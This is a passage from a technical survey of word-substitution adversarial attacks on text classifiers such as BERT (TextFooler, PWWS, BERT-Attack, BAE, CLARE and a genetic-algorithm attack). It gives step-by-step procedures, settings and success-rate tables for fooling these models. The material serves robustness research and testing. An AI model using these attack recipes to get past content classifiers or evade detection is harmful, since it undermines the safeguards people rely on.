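The accuracy figures are valid only if every altered text kept its correct label. Jin and colleagues had human judges label 100 MR sentences altered to fool the recurrent network and 100 SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT, each mixed with the originals. The labels of original and altered text agreed in 92% of cases for MR and 85% for SNLI. There is no baseline for how often judges would disagree about unaltered text, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary noise. If the attack caused all of the disagreement on SNLI, about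 13 of the 85 points that BERT lost there would be cases where its new answer was not clearly wrong. The remaining drop is still very large, but later work with stricter rules cut TextFooler's success rate much further.

### PWWS's results

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on convolutional and recurrent networks, not on BERT. One of the convolutional networks reads letters instead of words. Besides IMDB and AG's News, they used Yahoo! Answers, which sorts questions and answers into ten topics. They compared PWWS with four simpler attacks that also take their synonyms from WordNet. One of the four estimates the effect of each replacement from the model's gradients, and it did less damage than PWWS on every model. The other three work without gradients:

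- random replacement, which swaps each word for a randomly chosen synonym until the label changes;
- reading order, which uses the best synonym for each word but goes through the text from beginning to end;
- saliency order, which uses the best synonym for each word and ranks the words by S(w) alone.

The table gives the accuracy in percent after these three attacks and after PWWS, with the percentage of replaced words in brackets.

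| Dataset and model | Clean | Random | Reading order | Saliency order | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 86.6 | 45.4 (22.0) | 10.0 (15.1) | 9.6 (14.4) | 5.5 (3.8) |
| IMDB, recurrent | 84.9 | 37.8 (17.8) | 3.6 (4.3) | 3.9 (4.7) | 2.0 (3.4) |
| AG's News, letter-based | 89.7 | 67.8 (27.4) | 58.5 (26.5) | 62.5 (21.9) | 56.3 (18.9) |
| AG's News, convolutional | 90.6 | 74.1 (22.2) | 60.7 (20.3) | 59.7 (20.2) | 56.7 (16.8) |
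| Yahoo! Answers, recurrent | 92.0 | 74.5 (40.9) | 62.5 (37.1) | 62.5 (39.8) | 53.0 (35.1) |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 96.0 | 82.1 (31.7) | 69.2 (30.1) | 66.7 (30.4) | 57.7 (25.4) |

PWWS lowered accuracy the most and used the fewest replacements in every row. Saliency order was no better overall than replacing words from left to right. It left a lower accuracy than left-to-right order on three models, the same accuracy on one and a higher accuracy on two. The advantage of PWWS must therefore come mainly from testing in advance how effective each word's best synonym is, which is consistent with saliency having little influence on the ranking after the softmax.

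Choosing good synonyms also mattered more than choosing a good order. Accuracy fell by 9 to 35 points between random replacement and reading order, which differ mainly in that the latter uses the best synonym. Switching from reading order to PWWS, which changes only the order, lowered it by another 2 to 11 points.

TextFooler and PWWS each attacked a word-level convolutional network that classified about 91% of AG's News texts correctly. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 1.5% by replacing 15.2% of the words, while PWWS reduced it to 56.7% by replacing 16.8%. Although the networks differed in their details, most of this 55-point gap probably comes from the candidate replacements, since TextFooler's lists are far longer than the WordNet lists PWWS uses. The order in which PWWS replaced words made a difference of only 4 points on this dataset. Because the two attacks gave such different results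 on the same kind of network, neither figure alone is a reliable measure of its robustness.

Six crowdworkers also labelled original and altered texts. Their accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on reviews altered to fool the convolutional network, from 93% to 88% on those altered to fool the recurrent network, and from 63.9% to 58.0% on news items. Most altered texts evidently kept their label, but the drop of five or six points in each group suggests that some became harder to judge.

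One of the paper's examples is an IMDB review that complains at length about a film and includes the words "i gave this movie 1/10". PWWS replaced only "1/10" with "7", and the model went from 82.8% confidence in "negative" to 89.8% confidence in "positive". Replacing words in saliency order took sixteen changes to the same review, including "nose" to "nozzle", and ended at 50.0%. However, "7" is not a synonym of "1/10" and apparently comes from the rule for names, which also covers numbers. The model still made a real error, since the rest of the review makes the correct label obvious to a reader, but the error shows heavy reliance on the rating rather than a failure to recognise a paraphrase.

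### How much the ranking matters

Jin and colleagues tested their ranking directly by replacing it with a random order. They left the rest of TextFooler as it was and held the share of replaced words at the same level. BERT's after-attack accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | Share of words replaced (%) | After-attack accuracy, ranked (%) | After-attack accuracy, random order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
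| MR | 16.7 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
| AG's News | 22.0 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
| SNLI | 18.5 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

Replacing words in random order rather than by importance lowers TextFooler's success rate on MR from 87% to 21%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the ranking is crucial.

Yoo and colleagues got a very different result when they did not limit the number of replaced words. They compared several orders for replacing words in three search spaces, all with much stricter similarity limits than TextFooler's. These are the success rates against BERT on 500 MR sentences. The brackets show the percentage of words replaced, calculated only from sentences on which every method succeeded.

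| Order | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.6 (10.1) | 48.8 (9.9) | 53.4 (17.3) |
| Unknown-word marker | 17.8 (9.4) | 53.6 (7.8) | 55.6 (14.1) |
| Deletion | 17.0 (9.6) | 53.6 (7.7) | 54.0 (14.6) |
| PWWS | 21.0 (7.4) | 73.6 (6.2) | 58.2 (10.8) |

With candidates from the embeddings or WordNet, a random order did about as well as ranking by deletion. Deletion order gained less than 5 points over random order in 12 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source. The other three, with gains of 7 to 20 points, all used HowNet. A plausible explanation, which Yoo and colleagues did not test, is that HowNet's long candidate lists include many replacements that don't help the attack, and each one used moves the whole text closer to the limit set by the similarity constraints.

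The two experiments are compatible. An attack with unlimited replacements eventually reaches the important words in any order. If it may change only three words of a 20-word sentence, a random order will usually miss them. Ranking therefore does more to reduce the number of replacements than to increase the number of successful attacks, and the effect in Jin and colleagues' experiment is so large because they capped the replacements. They also do not say whether the random version had to stop at 16.7% in every sentence or only on average. A cap on every sentence would further disadvantage the random version, because the ranked version could go well beyond the average in difficult cases.

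Readers can infer little about the quality of a word ranking from an attack's success rate unless they also know the perturbation rate. When the number of replaced words is capped, however, the success rate depends heavily on the ranking. A model can look robust under a strict cap simply because the attack's importance scores were poor.

The PWWS order did better than deletion in all 15 combinations, usually by 1 to 6 points and once by 20. It also needed more queries. In the HowNet column above, it used 205 per successful attack, compared with 59 for deletion.

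### Where greedy choice fails

A greedy attack picks whatever looks best at each step and does not revisit earlier choices. Whether this works depends on how the effects of several replacements combine.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, analysed mathematically how to choose up to m replacements that raise the model's score for a chosen wrong label the most. In general the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But if replacements have diminishing returns, a greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Diminishing returns, or submodularity, means that a given replacement never adds more to the score after further changes have been made than it would have added before them.

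Lei and colleagues proved the property for two kinds of simplified network. One is a convolutional network with no softmax layer, non-overlapping windows and output weights that are never negative. For this network, the proof covers only replacements that raise the output. The other is a recurrent network whose running summary is a single number, with positive weights and a suitably shaped activation function. Nobody would use either as a classifier today, and the proofs do not cover BERT. However, Yoo and colleagues concluded from experiments that something close to diminishing returns may hold for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

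Even where the guarantee holds, reaching 63% of the best possible score for the wrong label may not be enough to change the prediction. The guarantee also applies only to a greedy search that measures every word's effect again after each replacement. The earlier attack by Kuleshov and colleagues worked this way. According to Wang and colleagues, it chose the best replacement at each step from the synonyms of all words. TextFooler and PWWS rank the words once, on the original text, and do not update the ranking after each replacement.

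Some words matter only in combination. In "hardly a masterpiece", the criticism needs both "hardly" and "masterpiece", and the effect of replacing one depends on whether the other has been replaced. A score computed by changing one word at a time cannot detect this. TextFooler partly accounts for it later, because it tests candidates in the current text, but it can no longer change the order in which it replaces words, and PWWS does not account for it at all.

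TextFooler has no step that restores an original word, so it keeps replacements that turn out to be unnecessary. In the invented example above, it replaced "tedious" for a gain of 0.05 and kept the change, even though replacing "dull" alone would have been enough. Unnecessary replacements raise the perturbation rate and lower the text's similarity to the original, which may rule out a more useful replacement later. A tester can remove some of them by restoring each replaced word in turn and checking whether the label stays wrong, which takes one query per word.

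**Redundant evidence.** A long review usually contains many signs of the writer's opinion. Suppose two sentences each clearly condemn a film, and the classifier is 0.98 confident that the review is negative. Deleting the key word of either sentence lowers the confidence only to 0.97, because the other sentence still supports the prediction, but replacing both words lowers it to 0.45. Each word has an importance score of only 0.01, so it may rank below a word that hardly matters. The second replacement lowers the confidence far more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

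Yoo and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In all three search spaces on Yelp, whose reviews are long, deletion order replaced about twice as many of BERT's input words as a greedy search that remeasured every word after each step. On the much shorter texts of MR and SNLI, it replaced only 16% to 42% more. Ranking the words only once also made the attack succeed less often. With HowNet candidates on MR, deletion order fooled BERT on 53.6% of sentences, compared with 78.6% for the search that remeasured.

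An attack can also choose replacements for several words together. Lei and colleagues used the model's gradients to pick five words at a time, then tried combinations of their replacements. With at most 20% of the words replaced, their method fooled a convolutional network on 45.4% of news articles, 45.3% of emails and 55.9% of Yelp reviews. A greedy search that replaced one word at a time with the same candidate replacements fooled it on 28.4%, 24.9% and 45.0%.

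Interactions between words may explain only part of that difference. The network used dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, during prediction as well as training. Its confidence therefore varied slightly between queries, and Lei and colleagues note that this noise could hide the effect of a single replacement. Changing five words at once has a larger effect that is easier to measure. Any greedy attack has the same difficulty when the model's scores vary randomly, and a low success rate against such a model may be due more to the noise than to robustness.

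## Proposing replacements with a masked language model

Replacements taken from a thesaurus or word embeddings don't depend on the surrounding sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that an attack using them may therefore try replacing "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor", while a masked language model is more likely to propose "terrible". The model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling a gap in the text, and an attack can use the most probable entries as candidates.

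That probability measures how well a word fits the sentence, not whether it preserves the meaning. In "the food was ___", both "good" and "bad" fit. Chiang and Lee examined BERT's 30 most probable candidates for words in AG's News. With the original word hidden, the 30 candidates included on average 0.08 WordNet synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. With the word visible, they included 0.14 and 0.09. The embeddings had produced more synonyms and fewer antonyms. Antonyms are probably more common when the attack targets a sentiment model, because reviews depend more on adjectives than news items do.

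The three best-known attacks of this kind are BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, all from 2020. They keep the greedy approach of TextFooler and PWWS but differ mainly in where the replacement words come from.

### BERT-Attack leaves the word visible

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, use one copy of BERT to attack another that they have trained as a classifier. The attack runs as follows:

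1. Replace each word in turn with a mask marker, query the target model, and rank the words by how far the score for the correct label falls. Keep only the top ε percent.
2. Feed the complete, unmasked text to the language model once, and take the K most probable words at every position.
3. For the next word in the ranking, discard candidates that are stop words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms.
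4. Try the remaining candidates one at a time. Stop at the first that changes the label. If none does, keep the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

A masked language model normally receives a text with a gap in it, but step 2 leaves the word in place. Li, Ma and colleagues explain this with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well, whereas leaving "cat" visible keeps the predictions closer to it. Leaving the word in also lets the model produce candidates for the whole text in one pass, although the candidates for later words then do not take earlier replacements into account.

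BERT-Attack stops at the first candidate that changes the classifier's prediction. This saves queries, but unlike TextFooler, it doesn't favor a close synonym for the last replacement. On SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words, it needed 16 queries per text. Ranking the words uses about eight of these, so the attack typically tried only about eight candidates per text.

BERT splits rare words into pieces, and a single prediction cannot replace a word made of several pieces. For these words, BERT-Attack combines the top K predictions for each piece and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model). With K = 48, a word of two pieces has 2,304 combinations and a word of three has 110,592. Scoring them requires no queries to the target model, but it takes computing time. Skipping such words raised BERT's after-attack accuracy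 on Yelp from 5.1% to 7.1%, so the combinations add little to the attack's strength.

### BAE hides the word or adds a new one

BAE ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does. It then hides the chosen word and takes the language model's 50 most probable predictions for the gap. The gap stands in the current version of the text, so the predictions take account of earlier changes. BAE can also open a new gap to the left or right of the chosen word and insert something there. Garg and Ramakrishnan test four modes:

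- replace the word;
- insert a word beside it;
- do one or the other, whichever works better;
- replace the word and then also insert one beside it.

The attack removes stop words from the predictions and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms. A replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word, and the new text must be similar enough to the old one, as measured by a sentence encoder. BAE then chooses among the remaining candidates the way TextFooler does.

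Only the replace mode is strictly a word-substitution attack. TextAttack implements only this mode, so a published "BAE" figure from that library does not measure the effect of insertions.

### CLARE also merges words

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, an attack that can replace the word at each position, insert a word after it, or merge two neighbouring words into one. Merging puts a single gap in place of both words, so "New York" could become "Seattle" or just "York". In the experiments, CLARE merged only noun phrases, which kept the results more grammatical. The model that fills the gaps is a small version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

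For each possible action, CLARE collects the words that meet a minimum probability and keep the text similar enough to the original. It tries each one on the target model and keeps the word that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. It then picks the best of the three actions at each position and applies them in order of effect, largest first, until the predicted label changes.

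Like PWWS, CLARE measures the best available change at every position before it makes any. BERT-Attack and BAE rank words without knowing whether a damaging replacement exists. When Li, Zhang and colleagues restricted CLARE to replacements, it fooled BERT on 66.7% of AG's News items, against 63.4% for BERT-Attack, and they attributed the difference to the better order. Measuring every change takes many queries, up to 6,900 before any filtering for a 46-word item with 50 candidates for each of three actions. The paper gives no query counts to compare with BERT-Attack's 213 on the same dataset.

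### One sentence through all three

Suppose a classifier labels Garg and Ramakrishnan's sentence "the food was good" as positive, and all three attacks start by replacing "good". The proposed replacements below are invented, except for "bad", which is Garg and Ramakrishnan's example.

| Attack and action | Input to the language model | Possible proposals |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack, replace | the food was good | great, fine, decent, bad |
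| BAE, replace | the food was ___ | delicious, bad, cold, free |
| BAE, insert | the food was ___ good | really, surprisingly, hardly |
| CLARE, replace | the food was ___ | delicious, bad, cold, free |
| CLARE, insert | the food was ___ good | very, not, never |
| CLARE, merge | ___ was good | everything, food, it |

BERT-Attack filters out "bad" as an antonym and tries "great", but the classifier still predicts "positive". The attack then tries "fine". If the prediction changes to "negative", the attack stops. The result is a good adversarial example because "the food was fine" is still mild praise.

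BAE also removes "bad", but it keeps "cold" because "cold" is an adjective like "good" and a dictionary would list its opposite as "hot", not "good". If "the food was cold" changes the label, BAE counts the attack as a success, even though the sentence is now a complaint and the new label is correct.

CLARE could insert "not" and turn "the food was good" into "the food was not good". It has no antonym filter, so only the similarity threshold could reject the new sentence, and it might not, because four of the five words are unchanged. BERT-Attack and BAE would both have discarded "not" as a stop word.

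### The settings in the papers and in TextAttack

Most people who run these attacks use a library implementation, whose settings differ from those in the papers. TextAttack's source code quotes correspondence that supplies several missing values.

| Setting | BERT-Attack | BAE, replace mode | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, paper | Top K | Top 50 | All above a minimum probability of 0.005 |
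| Candidates, TextAttack | Top 48 | Top 50 | Up to 50 per action; minimum probability 0.0005 (replace), 0 (insert), 0.005 (merge) |
| Minimum similarity, paper | Varies by dataset | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Minimum similarity, TextAttack | 0.2 | 0.936 | 0.7 |
| Cap on changes, paper | ε percent of words | None | T actions |
| Cap on changes, TextAttack | 40% of words | None | None |
| Antonym filter, paper | Sentiment tasks only | Sentiment tasks only | None |
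| Antonym filter, TextAttack | None | None | None |

*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) adopts CLARE's two thresholds. Since probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 words can exceed the minimum of 0.005 at each gap. TextAttack's minimum for replacements is ten times lower, which allows less fluent words, but it keeps at most 50 candidates.

The correspondence in TextAttack confirms that BERT-Attack used K = 48 for all datasets and a cap of 40% for most. It also shows that Li, Ma and colleagues generated all the altered texts before checking similarity, then discarded those with low scores. Their minimum was between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI, though a minimum near zero excludes almost nothing. TextAttack instead applies a single minimum of 0.2 during the search, which is much looser than the original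 minimum for long reviews.

BAE sets a minimum similarity of 0.8, but according to the correspondence in TextAttack, the original code compared only a window of 15 words around the change. It also compared each new text with the version just before the change, so small losses of similarity could accumulate. For texts shorter than 15 words, it lowered the minimum to 0.1, which accepts almost anything. Four of the seven datasets in the BAE paper have an average length below 15 words: Amazon (10.3), Yelp (11.7), TREC (7.6) and MPQA (3.2). The similarity filter can rarely have rejected a candidate on those datasets. TextAttack compares each new text with the original, but it skips the check for short texts.

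TextAttack also changes the threshold from 0.8 to 0.936 because the original code left out a division by π. This correction makes sense if the original code scored the angle between the two sentence vectors, in which case 0.8 allowed an angle of up to 0.2 radians. But TextAttack applies 0.936 to the plain cosine, which allows up to 0.36 radians. A plain cosine threshold of 0.8, as the paper describes it, would allow up to 0.64 radians. A tester who reports "BAE with a threshold of 0.8" should say which of these limits the code applies.

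For BAE, OpenAttack, another attack library, also defaults to 50 candidates and replacement only, but it sets a threshold of 0.3 on the prediction score, while TextAttack sets none. TextAttack's version of CLARE also differs from the paper in its search, because it tests all the remaining actions again after each change, while the paper scores them once, on the original text.

### Comparisons with TextFooler

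Li, Ma and colleagues attacked BERT on the test samples that Jin and colleagues had used. In each cell below, the first figure is for BERT-Attack and the second for TextFooler.

| Dataset | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words replaced (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 11.4 / 13.6 | 4.4 / 6.1 | 454 / 1,134 |
| Yelp | 5.1 / 6.6 | 4.1 / 12.8 | 273 / 743 |
| AG's News | 10.6 / 12.5 | 15.4 / 22.0 | 213 / 357 |
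| Fake News | 15.5 / 19.3 | 1.1 / 11.7 | 1,558 / 4,403 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 7.4 / 4.0 | 12.4 / 18.5 | 16 / 60 |
| MultiNLI (matched), premise | 11.9 / 25.3 | 7.9 / 26.5 | 44 / 152 |

The two attacks left BERT with almost the same accuracy on reviews and news, but BERT-Attack changed fewer words and needed fewer queries. It did worse on SNLI hypotheses, where the language model has only a few words of context, and much better on the longer premises of MultiNLI.

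TextFooler checked part of speech and similarity during the search, while BERT-Attack had no part-of-speech check and filtered by similarity only after generating the altered texts. Most of the TextFooler figures are identical to those Jin and colleagues had published, so Li, Ma and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the attack again.

BERT-Attack was also faster, taking 16.0 seconds per IMDB review compared with 42.4 for TextFooler. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack comes with a warning that it is "super slow" and a suggestion to use fewer candidates.

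BAE's replace mode was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets. On MR, it reduced accuracy to 44.1%, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler. The modes that insert words reduced accuracy further, to 32.1% with insertion alone, 20.3% when the attack chose between replacing and inserting, and 19.2% when it did both. Against convolutional and recurrent networks, the replace mode beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacements predicted by BERT disturb a BERT classifier less because the two models started from the same parameters.

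CLARE's experiments offer some support for that idea. When BERT filled the gaps instead of the small RoBERTa, CLARE's success rate against a BERT classifier on AG's News hardly changed (78.4% with BERT, 79.1% with RoBERTa), but it had to modify 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. However, RoBERTa may be the better language model, and nobody ran the same comparison on a classifier unrelated to BERT.

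Several of BAE's comparisons also rest on very few texts. Its Amazon, Yelp and IMDB datasets are collections of single sentences with 100 test examples each. At an accuracy of 30%, the sampling error is about nine points either way, so the gap on Yelp between 31% for the replace mode and 27% for TextFooler is too small to show a difference between them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues gave all the attacks in their comparison the same local similarity check. They also added a version of TextFooler that uses GPT-2, a small text-generating model, to discard candidates that fit the context poorly. These are the results against BERT on texts of up to 100 words:

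| Attack | Success rate, Yelp / AG's News (%) | Words modified (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0 / 56.1 | 16.6 / 23.3 | 163 / 331 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 34.0 / 23.1 | 17.4 / 21.9 | 90 / 145 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8 / 63.4 | 10.7 / 7.9 | 91 / 91 |
| CLARE | 79.7 / 79.1 | 10.3 / 6.1 | 84 / 86 |

The original texts had perplexities of 52 and 63. Making TextFooler's words fit the sentence cut its success rate by more than half, so many of its successes evidently depended on words no writer would have used there. BERT-Attack and CLARE reached similar fluency without that drop in success rate, which is the best evidence that proposing words in context is more effective than filtering a fixed list.

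Even so, the experimental setup affected success rates more than the choice of attack did. On AG's News, the published accuracies for TextFooler and BERT-Attack correspond to success rates of 86.7% and 88.7%. In the comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the same attacks succeeded 56.1% and 63.4% of the time. Their classifier had similar clean accuracy, but they used a different similarity check and kept the punctuation in the texts. They had noticed that removing punctuation makes the classifier easier to fool. TextFooler's success rate on MR also varied, from 86.6% in Jin and colleagues' experiment to 64.0% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's.

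In another experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model's proposals with 200 words drawn at random for each gap and kept the minimum similarity of 0.7. CLARE's success rate on AG's News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, and perplexity nearly doubled. The similarity check alone therefore let through enough unsuitable words to defeat the classifier almost every time. When they instead removed the similarity check and kept the language model, the success rate rose only to 82.4%.

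### What human judges made of the results

Each paper asked people to rate the altered texts, but they asked different questions.

For BERT-Attack, three annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts per task. The majority label was correct for 91% of the original and 85% of the altered reviews on IMDB, and for 90% and 70% of the texts on MultiNLI. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the drop on MultiNLI to premise and hypothesis sharing many words, so that changing those words makes the pair hard to judge. It is at least as likely that many of the changes altered the correct label. This evaluation did not include TextFooler.

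Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators rated BAE and TextFooler on three datasets. They recognised the intended sentiment in 84% to 85% of texts from BAE's replace mode and 79% to 83% of TextFooler's, compared with 90% to 96% of the originals. On a five-point scale for naturalness, the originals in one dataset averaged 4.26, BAE's replacements 3.91 and TextFooler's 3.17. Adding insertions to BAE raised the sentence encoder's similarity score, because an insertion keeps all the original words, but lowered the human ratings.

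Five judges compared each of 300 news items altered by CLARE with TextFooler's version of the same item. They found CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56% of judgments and TextFooler's in 16%. For fluency and grammar, they preferred CLARE's in 42% of judgments and TextFooler's in 9%, and the rest were neutral. But judges identified the correct topic for 68% of CLARE's texts and 70% of TextFooler's, a difference within the margin of error. They did so for only 71% of the originals, so this test could hardly have revealed much damage.

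People judging meaning were also instructed to ignore differences in names and numbers. A judge was therefore supposed to overlook the new city when CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT" in a baseball report.

### Errors that read well

A bad synonym from the embeddings is usually obvious even without seeing the original text. In a news item about Sprint, for example, TextFooler changed "deliver live television" to "doing viva television". CLARE changed the same phrase to "deliver cable television", which reads well but describes a different service, so a reader can only detect the error by comparing it with the original.

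Further examples from Li, Zhang and colleagues show how fluent changes can affect the label:

- A Yelp reviewer wrote that a broth "doesn't just taste like hot water". CLARE inserted "bland" before "like" and "awfully" before "fast" later in the review. The classifier switched to negative, and a reader might at least hesitate, since "doesn't just taste bland" suggests that blandness is one of several faults.
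- In an entailment pair, "nothing happened" became "nothing unexpected happened". The hypothesis mentions a spell that did not work. The original premise leaves open whether there was a spell, while the new one suggests that things went as planned, so the classifier's answer of "contradiction" is defensible.
- A description of "two specific types of SUVs" became "two specific manufacturers of SUVs", and the predicted category changed from transportation to company.

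BERT-Attack produced a similar case on MultiNLI by changing the premise "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The hypothesis is that all of the rooms have balconies. The dataset's label is contradiction, because people take "some" to imply "not all", but the classifier predicted "neutral" after the change. Strictly speaking, the new premise does not rule out the hypothesis.

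Other successful attacks expose real errors by the classifier. BERT-Attack changed "story" to "plot" in a negative film review, and the prediction became positive. BAE turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The classifier labelled the new sentence negative, although it is more favourable than the original.

To tell the two kinds of replacement apart, a tester can first have someone label the altered text without seeing the original. This catches replacements that change the label, such as "good" to "cold". Comparing the two texts side by side then catches replacements that keep the label but change the facts. Checking only for fluency will miss nearly all replacements of both kinds.

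The antonym filters address only part of the problem. BERT-Attack filters with a synonym dictionary and BAE with the counter-fitted embeddings. Such a filter can remove "bad" as a substitute for "good", but "cold" is not an antonym of "good", so the filter may leave it in. In one of BAE's examples, "Our server was great" became "Our server was decent", which is weaker praise but not the opposite. Both attacks filter antonyms only for sentiment tasks, and not for entailment, where replacing "some" with "many" can matter.

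Li, Ma and colleagues concede that their candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words. Earlier in the paper, they argue that the candidates are all reasonable, because raising K lowered the average similarity score by less than 2%. That argument depends on a sentence encoder giving a clearly lower score when a single word reverses the meaning, and the encoder's higher scores for BAE's insertions are a reason to doubt that it does.

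TextAttack's versions of the three attacks have no antonym filter. On a sentiment model, its BERT-Attack and BAE can therefore replace "good" with "bad" whenever the swap passes the similarity check, and BAE skips that check on short texts. Before using either attack on reviews, a tester should add an antonym filter and count how many successful attacks it eliminates.

### Later variants

Waghela (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, criticises BERT-Attack for setting a fixed limit on changes and neglecting similarity, and proposes a gradient-based version, PGD-BERT-Attack. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, claim to adapt changes to the context of whole sentences, paragraphs and documents.

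They report large gains over BERT-Attack. On AG's News, their attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 6.7% by replacing 8.6% of the words, while BERT-Attack reduced it to 10.6% by replacing 15.4%. Their attack needed 154 queries, compared with 213 for BERT-Attack, and its average similarity was 0.94, compared with 0.63.

There are several reasons not to rely on these figures yet. The method section allows synonyms from WordNet or a masked language model, but the implementation uses only WordNet and pools all of a word's senses. It uses BERT for embeddings and gradients. The attack needs those gradients, while BERT-Attack needs only scores, so their query counts reflect different kinds of access. The BERT-Attack figures match those of Li, Ma and colleagues exactly, although Waghela and colleagues say they ran that attack themselves. The results section also calls the attack under test "PGD-BERT",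 the name of the 2024 method, so it is unclear which of the two produced the numbers.

The printed formula for the attack is also wrong. It adds the classifier's loss to λ times the distance between the original and altered texts, but the attack should increase the loss while keeping the distance small. Maximising the sum favours texts further from the original, while minimising it favours leaving the prediction correct. A minus sign before λ would fix this.

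## Searching with genetic algorithms and particle swarms

A greedy attack works on a single text, so it passes over a replacement that does little now but would matter later. In the earlier example of a review with two damning sentences, the classifier's output barely changes until the key words in both have been replaced. An attack that keeps many altered texts can keep one with the first key word replaced and another with the second, even though neither change has much effect alone, and combine them later.

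Genetic algorithms and particle swarms both need the model's confidence scores. They also make many choices at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different results. A tester should record the random seed or repeat the run.

### The genetic attack step by step

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) first choose the wrong label they want the classifier to give. The fitness of an altered text is the classifier's confidence in that label. Wang and colleagues describe the same attack as minimizing confidence in the correct label. The two goals are equivalent with two labels, but with three they can favor different words, because a word that lowers confidence in "entailment" may raise confidence in "neutral" when the attacker wants "contradiction".

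The attack changes words with a subroutine called Perturb, which makes one replacement:

1. Pick a word at random, leaving out common articles and prepositions. A word's chance of selection is proportional to the number of neighbours it has within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings.
2. Take its nearest neighbours within that distance, up to a maximum of 8.
3. Try each neighbour in the sentence and keep the 4 that a language model rates as the best fit for the surrounding words.
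4. Query the target model with these 4 versions, and keep the one with the highest fitness.

The paper says that the new word should raise the fitness, but its listed steps do not cover the case where none of the four words raises it.

The main procedure builds generations of 60 texts:

1. Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times. Each text in this first population differs from the original by one word.
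2. Measure the fitness of every text. If the fittest one gets the chosen wrong label, return it and stop.
3. Copy the fittest text unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill each of the other 59 places with a "child" of two parents. The attack draws the parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
5. At each position, give the child the word of one parent or the other with equal probability. This step is called crossover. The positions always line up because the attack never adds or removes words.
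6. Apply Perturb to the child, and go back to step 2 when the generation is full.

The attack fails on a text if it finds no adversarial example within 20 generations, or if it has to change more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% of the words in an entailment hypothesis.

### One generation with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier is 0.98 confident that this review is negative: "From the start to the end, the plot is thin and the jokes are stale." The attacker wants the label "positive", so the original has a fitness of 0.02. To keep the example small, the population has four texts instead of 60.

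| Text | Replacement | Fitness | Chance of being drawn as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | thin → slim | 0.04 | 20% |
| B | stale → dated | 0.05 | 25% |
| C | jokes → gags | 0.03 | 15% |
| D | plot → storyline | 0.08 | 40% |

No text is classified as positive, so the attack copies D, the fittest, into the next generation and creates three children:

- The first has parents A and B. It happens to take "slim" from A and "dated" from B, which together raise the fitness to 0.40. Perturb then picks "jokes", and "gags" raises the fitness to 0.52.
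- The second has parents B and D but takes the original word at both changed positions, so crossover gives back the original review. Perturb changes "thin" to "slim", for a fitness of 0.04.
- The third has D as both parents. Perturb changes "stale" to "dated", for a fitness of 0.11.

At the next check, the classifier labels the first child positive, and the attack returns it. The child differs from the original in 3 of 15 words, which is the attack's 20% limit. A search that kept only the best text would have continued from D and dropped A, B and C.

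This run was lucky. The chance of drawing A and B as the two parents is 2 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 10%, and a child of that pair inherits both changes one time in four, so any given child has a 2.5% chance of combining them by crossover. If a population of 60 contained the same four texts in equal numbers, the chance that at least one of its 59 children combined them this way would be about 78%. Perturb can also combine the changes if it happens to pick "stale" in a child that already contains "slim".

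The sampling rule also affects how often weak texts become parents. In the example, D is 2.7 times as likely as C to be chosen. TextAttack instead uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.3, which in its standard form would make D only 1.2 times as likely, so weak texts would be chosen more often.

### Results of the genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network trained on IMDB, which had a test accuracy of 90%, and an SNLI model with 83%. The SNLI model adds up the word vectors of each sentence, so it ignores word order. The attacks used 1,000 texts from IMDB and 500 from SNLI, all of which the models had classified correctly.

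| | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the genetic attack | 97% | 70% |
| Words changed by the genetic attack | 14.7% | 23% |
| Success rate of Perturb on a single text | 52% | not run |
| Words changed by Perturb on a single text | 19% | not run |
| Average time per success | 43.5 seconds | 5 seconds |

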